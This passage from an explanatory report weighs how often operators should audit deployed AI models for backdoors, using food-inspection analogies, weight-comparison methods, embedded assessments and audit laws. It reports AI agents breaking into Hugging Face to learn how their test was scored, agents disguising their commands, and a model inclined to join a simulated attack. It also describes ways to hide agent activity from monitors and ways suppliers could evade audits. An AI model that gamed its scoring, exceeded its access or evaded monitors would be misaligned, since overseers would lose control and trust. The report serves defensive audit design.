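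This was a simulation, so it is much weaker evidence than the Chilean trial. It assumes that an inspector would have found the same violation on a different date, and that restaurant owners wouldn't have reacted to the new order of inspections. It doesn't compare announced inspections with unannounced ones either.

Singh, Shah and colleagues re-examined the model in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2022) and found that its predictions depended heavily on who did the inspection. The strictest group of inspectors cited critical violations in 41% of their visits and the most lenient in 2.5%. The researchers looked at restaurants that more than one group had inspected and confirmed that the difference came from the inspectors, not the restaurants. The model therefore moved the strict inspectors' restaurants to the front of the queue. In two of the city's nine regions, finding a critical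 violation would have taken at least ten days longer than the average.

An operator who uses past audit results to decide which AI models to audit first could make the same mistake. If a scanner flags one family of models more often than another, auditors will keep going back to the first family. A model with a backdoor that the scanner can't detect will have a clean record and go to the back of the queue.

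### How far the fish market resembles an AI audit

Frequent audits may have backfired in Chile, where vendors could change tactics after every visit. A backdoor stays the same as long as the model's weights do, so repeated scans don't make it harder to detect. An operator that scans its own copy of a model in private therefore doesn't need to worry that frequent audits will backfire in this way.

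In an AI audit, a supplier or intruder can adapt by changing when they introduce a backdoor and what kind they use. They can learn from an audit only if they can see part of it. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers receives every test prompt, so frequent tests at regular times could reveal what the operator looks for and when. A supplier can also learn from an explanation of why a model failed, so operators should be careful about how much detail they share. Keeping audits private helps little if the scanner is public, because attackers can run it themselves.

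The finding that sales moved to other days and markets probably applies well to AI audits. A supplier who knows that an operator audits only major releases could put a backdoor in a minor update, and an intruder could pick the model that gets the least attention. Sernapesca couldn't inspect 280 markets every day, but an operator can often close this gap by auditing every update.

Evidence can also last longer in AI audits. An inspector who arrives the day after an illegal sale finds nothing, but an operator who holds a model's weights can keep a copy of every version and test it months later, perhaps with a method that didn't exist when the model was in use. A supplier who removes a backdoor before an expected audit can't remove it from those copies. Testing old versions won't undo any harm, but it makes planting a backdoor riskier for a supplier with a reputation to protect. An operator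 who uses a model through an online interface has no such copies, so the timing of tests matters much as it does for the fish inspectors.

Persistent misses in backdoor audits closely resemble the case of the "frozen" hake. Inspectors could see the fish and let it pass, so more frequent inspections would not have solved the problem. The agency would have had to change how its inspectors handled frozen hake.

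The effect sizes from Chile, including the 13-point advantage of unpredictable visits, can't be used to estimate how many backdoors a surprise audit would prevent. Before the inspections began, about 43% of the vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake, and every vendor was a known person whom an official could fine. Planted backdoors are probably far rarer, and an anonymous attacker who poisons public training data has little to fear from an audit.

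AI operators also have no equivalent of the mystery shoppers, who showed how much the inspectors were missing. The closest substitute would be to add models with planted backdoors to those the auditors examine, without telling them which ones. This would measure how many backdoors the auditors miss, but not whether suppliers behave better under one schedule than another. To test that, researchers could pay teams to hide backdoors in a series of model updates, reward them for each one that survives, and randomly assign the teams to different audit schedules.

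## Known cases and current audit schedules for deployed models

The best audit interval depends on how often new backdoors appear, which has to be estimated from models in real use. Security companies have reported malicious code in hundreds of model files. Backdoors in the weights are much harder to confirm, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how many exist.

### Malicious code in model files

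An attacker can tamper with a model's code or its weights (The Hacker News, 2026). Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold a program that runs as soon as someone loads the model. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel) describes one that connects the server to the attacker, who can then control it. An attacker can also add a script to a model's package that steals login details when the model starts.

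JFrog, a security company, found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models (fewer than 1 in 2,500) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Verma and Patel cite JFrog's study in their article for Trend Micro, another security company, which sells protection against such attacks.

Code of this kind attacks the computer that loads the file and need not change the model's answers. A scanner can look for it without running the model, and an analyst can confirm what it finds by reading the code. Malware inside the weights isn't necessarily a backdoor either. In EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that Verma and Patel describe, researchers used a model's weights only to store malware, hiding it in the least significant digits. The model performed almost as well as before.

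JFrog's figure therefore can't be used as the base rate for backdoors. It counts uploaded files, some of which nobody may ever use, and it covers only what a code scanner can detect.

### Reported backdoors in the weights

To confirm a backdoor in the weights of a deployed model, an investigator would need the model file and a trigger that reliably sets off the behaviour, and would have to show that someone planted the backdoor in a model people were using. The sleeper agent models don't meet the last condition because researchers made them for an experiment.

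One incident on Verma and Patel's list might qualify. It dates from 2023 and comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to their summary, attackers exploited weaknesses in online stores of packaged software and distributed backdoored models through trusted channels. Verma and Patel don't name a model, a trigger or a victim, or say whether the attackers changed the weights or the code packaged with them, so this is best treated as an unconfirmed claim.

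Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* cites a report that websites operated by Russia publish propaganda for AI developers to collect as training data. This could give a model a political slant, but a slant that appears in all conversations has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

In November 2026, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its weight-editing technique, but that statement does not cover other techniques. Such an attack could also go unnoticed, because Help Net Security reports that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence", though he agreed that the research justified preparation.

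### Why few known cases don't show a low arrival rate

A backdoor becomes a known case only if somebody tests the model, the test catches the backdoor and the finder publishes the result. Suppose a million models are in use and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. Auditors have tested a random 1 in 1,000 of all the models with a scanner that catches half of backdoors, and half of their finds become public. The expected number of known cases is:

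1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25

If 1,000 backdoored models were in use, there would be a 78% chance of no known cases. Having no known cases would be surprising, with a probability below 5%, only if more than about 1.2% of models had backdoors.

The same tests could also raise false alarms, so a single reported detection would need confirmation before anyone counted it.

These numbers are illustrative, but there are good reasons to think few models get a serious test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, which introduced its scanner for openly available models, appeared only in February 2026. Verma and Patel say many organisations test a model only on the task they want it for. Miyazono argues that nobody has both the motive and the resources to solve the problem. In his view, the leading developers are busy racing each other, non-profit groups are too small, and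 the US government's TrojAI programme works on the right problem at too small a scale.

A backdoor may go unnoticed even after it causes harm. If a coding assistant occasionally writes a security flaw, its users will probably assume the flaw is an ordinary mistake.

Backdoors in weights could still be rare, because an attacker who wants to control a server can instead put ordinary malware in a model file, which takes no knowledge of how to train or edit a model. That might change as these attacks become easier. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, a simple classifier trained on about 50 examples could recognise the Lazarus trigger, and the attack needs no more computing power than running the model. According to the same report, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered most of the technique by itself.

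The arrival rate in the interval formula depends on how often the operator installs updates and who can change the model's files, so even an accurate count of backdoored models wouldn't provide it. An operator who never updates a model and tightly controls its weights has a low arrival rate, even if many models on public sites are backdoored.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how an automated program was scoring their test. A break-in at a site that distributes models is a good reason for its users to check their files again, even though this one isn't evidence that anyone changed a model.

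Miyazono proposes a $250 million US government pilot in which one team would try to poison training data harmlessly and another would try to detect the poisoning. The pilot could measure what share of planted backdoors the defenders catch, but not how often real attackers plant them. To estimate that, auditors would need to test a random sample of deployed models and publish the clean results as well as the detections.

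### Microsoft's advice to test at every change

Microsoft advises auditors to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. How often they test then depends on how often the model changes, so they don't need to estimate how often backdoors are introduced.

Whether the schedule catches a backdoor depends mostly on how it got in.

| How the backdoor got in | Would comparing checkpoints catch it? |
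|---|---|
| Someone edited a few neurons before the operator received the checkpoint | Probably, if the declared base is genuine, because a few weight vectors change by a large amount |
| Someone edited the stored weights between updates | Only if the edit is still there at the next comparison |
| A supplier fine-tuned the model on poisoned examples | Sometimes, because legitimate changes can hide the planted one |
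| Someone poisoned the base model's original training data | No, because both models contain the backdoor |
| The base model has a backdoor that fine-tuning activates | No, because the comparison takes the base as clean |
| Someone put instructions in an agent's memory or plugins | No, because the weights haven't changed |

The second case leaves a gap in the schedule. If an intruder edits the weights in March and the supplier sends a complete new checkpoint in April, the update overwrites the edit, and the operator compares only the new file with the base. The backdoor could have been active for a month without anyone ever finding it. A daily file-integrity check would close this gap, and so would comparing the outgoing checkpoint with the base before replacing it.

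The failures in the last three rows are persistent misses. To find a backdoor in the base model, the operator would need another method, such as trigger extraction, or a base model it has better reason to trust.

Microsoft's schedule does not call for retesting a model when a better test becomes available. An operator who follows only this schedule will not use a new scanner until the model's next update, and will never use it on a model that does not change.

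Microsoft also recommends tests for hidden triggers and, according to ITPro, scans of every upload for unusual neurons, weight patterns or behaviour. For its Foundry platform, it is developing automated weight analysis, as well as checks on where models come from and who may publish them. Help Net Security advises operators to give agents only the permissions they need, isolate the code agents write, restrict their network access and require human approval for risky actions. These precautions reduce the damage from a backdoor that audits miss.

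### Four ways to time an outside assessment

Microsoft's advice is for companies that hold a model's weights. Outside evaluators need permission from the largest developers to come in, so those developers have some control over the timing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) considers how to arrange such visits. The paper comes mainly from GovAI, an AI governance research group. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's.

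They consider four options for the timing:

- **At the developer's discretion.** The two sides agree on each visit separately. This is easy to start and suits pilots, but long gaps can follow, and developers may invite evaluators when they expect a good result.
- **Periodic.** Visits follow a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Evaluators can compare results over time and check whether the developer has fixed earlier problems. But the dates may not match the times of greatest risk, and the developer can prepare for them.
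- **Event-based.** A visit follows an agreed trigger, such as a large gain in capability, new permissions for AI agents, a serious incident or the failure of a safety control. This puts scarce evaluators where the risk has changed. However, many triggers are visible only to the developer, who has to report them honestly, and some occur only after the harm.
- **Unannounced.** The developer knows that a visit will come within some period, but not when. Nuclear, drug and food inspectors already work this way. Evaluators are more likely to see normal practice, but the developer may have to arrange security checks and staff at short notice.

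The arrival of new weights is an unusually clear trigger for an event-based schedule of backdoor audits. Evaluators with access to the storage system could verify from file fingerprints that the weights had changed, without waiting for the developer to tell them. They could also run an audit when a new detection method appears, which they would know about themselves.

Charnock and colleagues note that making an audit a surprise adds little when the developer can't easily change what the evaluators will examine. An archived set of weights is one example, provided the evaluators can confirm it's the version in use. Surprise is more useful for checking who can write to the weight files or whether staff follow the rules for approving updates.

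### The case for continuous assessment

Charnock and colleagues regard all four options as temporary. They recommend that evaluators stay at the largest developers continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Serious incidents and major changes would lead to additional investigations.

Their main argument is that findings go out of date. Developers regularly deploy new models internally, give them new tools and change the systems that monitor them, so a visit in March may reveal little about conditions in June. Evaluators who stay can investigate a change when it happens and test whether a repair still works later. They also don't have to repeat the paperwork or spend weeks relearning how a company's systems work. US regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a permanent presence at the largest banks.

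Audits could expose a developer's trade secrets to evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues argue that company laptops, supervision and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the risk. They add that if evaluators have remote access, someone who steals their credentials might be able to copy the weights or insert a backdoor. An operator who gives outside auditors remote access should therefore treat that access as a possible source of backdoors.

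Evaluators may also find something embarrassing or legally damaging to the developer. Charnock and colleagues accept this risk because the assessment is meant to find problems. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive details, but not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Some developers may reject these terms while participation is voluntary, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the risk could discourage well-meaning companies while protecting those that refuse to take part.

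A harder objection to answer is that few organisations can do this work, and placing staff permanently at one company makes them unavailable to other companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each developer, and expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators. Evaluators who stay for years might also become too close to the company, so colleagues who work elsewhere would review their findings.

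Charnock and colleagues concede that continuous assessment is hard to justify where systems change slowly, although they expect such cases to be uncommon. A released model's weights are one such case, since they don't change between updates. Continuous access is more useful during training, when evaluators can examine intermediate checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research's warning that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, may appear during training but no longer be visible by release.

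The paper's minimum programme covers the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it doesn't include a dedicated backdoor test. Alignment tests might reveal a backdoor, but general tests can miss serious problems. The paper describes an Anthropic model that had a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had found no severe misalignment. The paper lists training-data integrity and weight protection, which matter more directly for backdoors, only as possible later uses.

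### What METR's assessments covered

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic. METR reported in March 2026 that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the system didn't cover agents that ran outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it missed helper agents that other agents started. Changing one setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitor by making it appear to come from elsewhere. Simple tricks also led the monitors to ignore bad behaviour, even when their instructions warned of the trick.

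Anthropic fixed the gap for helper agents within 24 hours. The misleading setting is a good example of what an evaluator inside a company can find, because it would have been hard to discover from outside. But in its account, METR doesn't mention any test of what happened after an alarm, such as whether a person reviewed it in time.

The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and provide more complete data. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

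OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for repairs. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. About 10% of agent activity was missing from the records, and in roughly 7% of the records the agents had disguised some of the commands they ran.

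OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond a general description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise in its report. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some editorial decisions.

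One assessment tested a runtime monitor and the other reconstructed what agents had done, so neither was a backdoor audit. But they show how limited an outside investigation can be, even when the company cooperates, and how much one can cost. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, not counting staff time. If a backdoor audit cost that much instead of the $20,000 in the earlier example, the best interval between audits with a perfect test would rise from 5.4 months to two years.

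### What laws and company policies require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement starts a year later. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

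The act requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section that sets out its duties. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the developer must publish and annually update a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, covering cybersecurity and outside evaluations among other subjects. It must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

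The Illinois audit therefore checks whether the developer has complied with the act, and the audit clause doesn't itself require testing the model for backdoors. If a developer's framework promised such a test for every new version, an auditor could check that it was done, but a developer whose framework didn't mention backdoors might pass the audit without anyone having looked for one. A compliance audit could still help indirectly, by checking who can change the weights or whether the developer keeps reliable training records.

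According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the act also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These reports aren't audits, but they could prompt a backdoor audit.

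California's SB 53 similarly sets a default three-month schedule for summaries of internal risk assessments. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further in that it calls for tests of the model itself. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The clause doesn't specify backdoor tests or an interval between evaluations, though an evaluator could choose to include a backdoor scan.

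The developers' own policies leave them more discretion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for evaluations by company staff and by outside parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same words about external evaluations. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". None of the three commitments sets a date or mentions a backdoor test. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors.

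These rules and promises cover the companies that develop the most capable models. A bank that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it would probably not count as a large developer under the Illinois act, although it faces most of the risks that Microsoft's guidance addresses. The schedules available to such an operator are recommendations from security companies and researchers.

| Source of the schedule | Status | How often | What prompts extra work | Does it include a backdoor test? |
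|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required from 2028 | Independent audit every year | Incidents and new or substantially modified models require reports | The audit clause covers compliance only |
| California and New York laws | Required | No independent audit; California has three-monthly risk summaries by default | No audit to extend | No audit required |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to signatories | No interval in the clause | No trigger in the clause | Requires model evaluations, but doesn't name backdoors |
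| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies on outside evaluation | Voluntary | When appropriate or feasible | The developer's judgement | Not in the commitments quoted above |
| Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Ongoing access | Not specified in the promise | Not specified in the promise |
| Charnock and colleagues | Recommended | Continuous, with reports at least every three months | Serious incidents or major changes | Alignment tests, but no dedicated backdoor test |
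| Microsoft, as reported by Help Net Security | Recommended | Before deployment and after each update | Each update | Yes, by comparing weights and testing for hidden triggers |
| Verma and Patel | Recommended | Before using any pre-trained model | No later trigger specified | Yes, by testing the model's behaviour |
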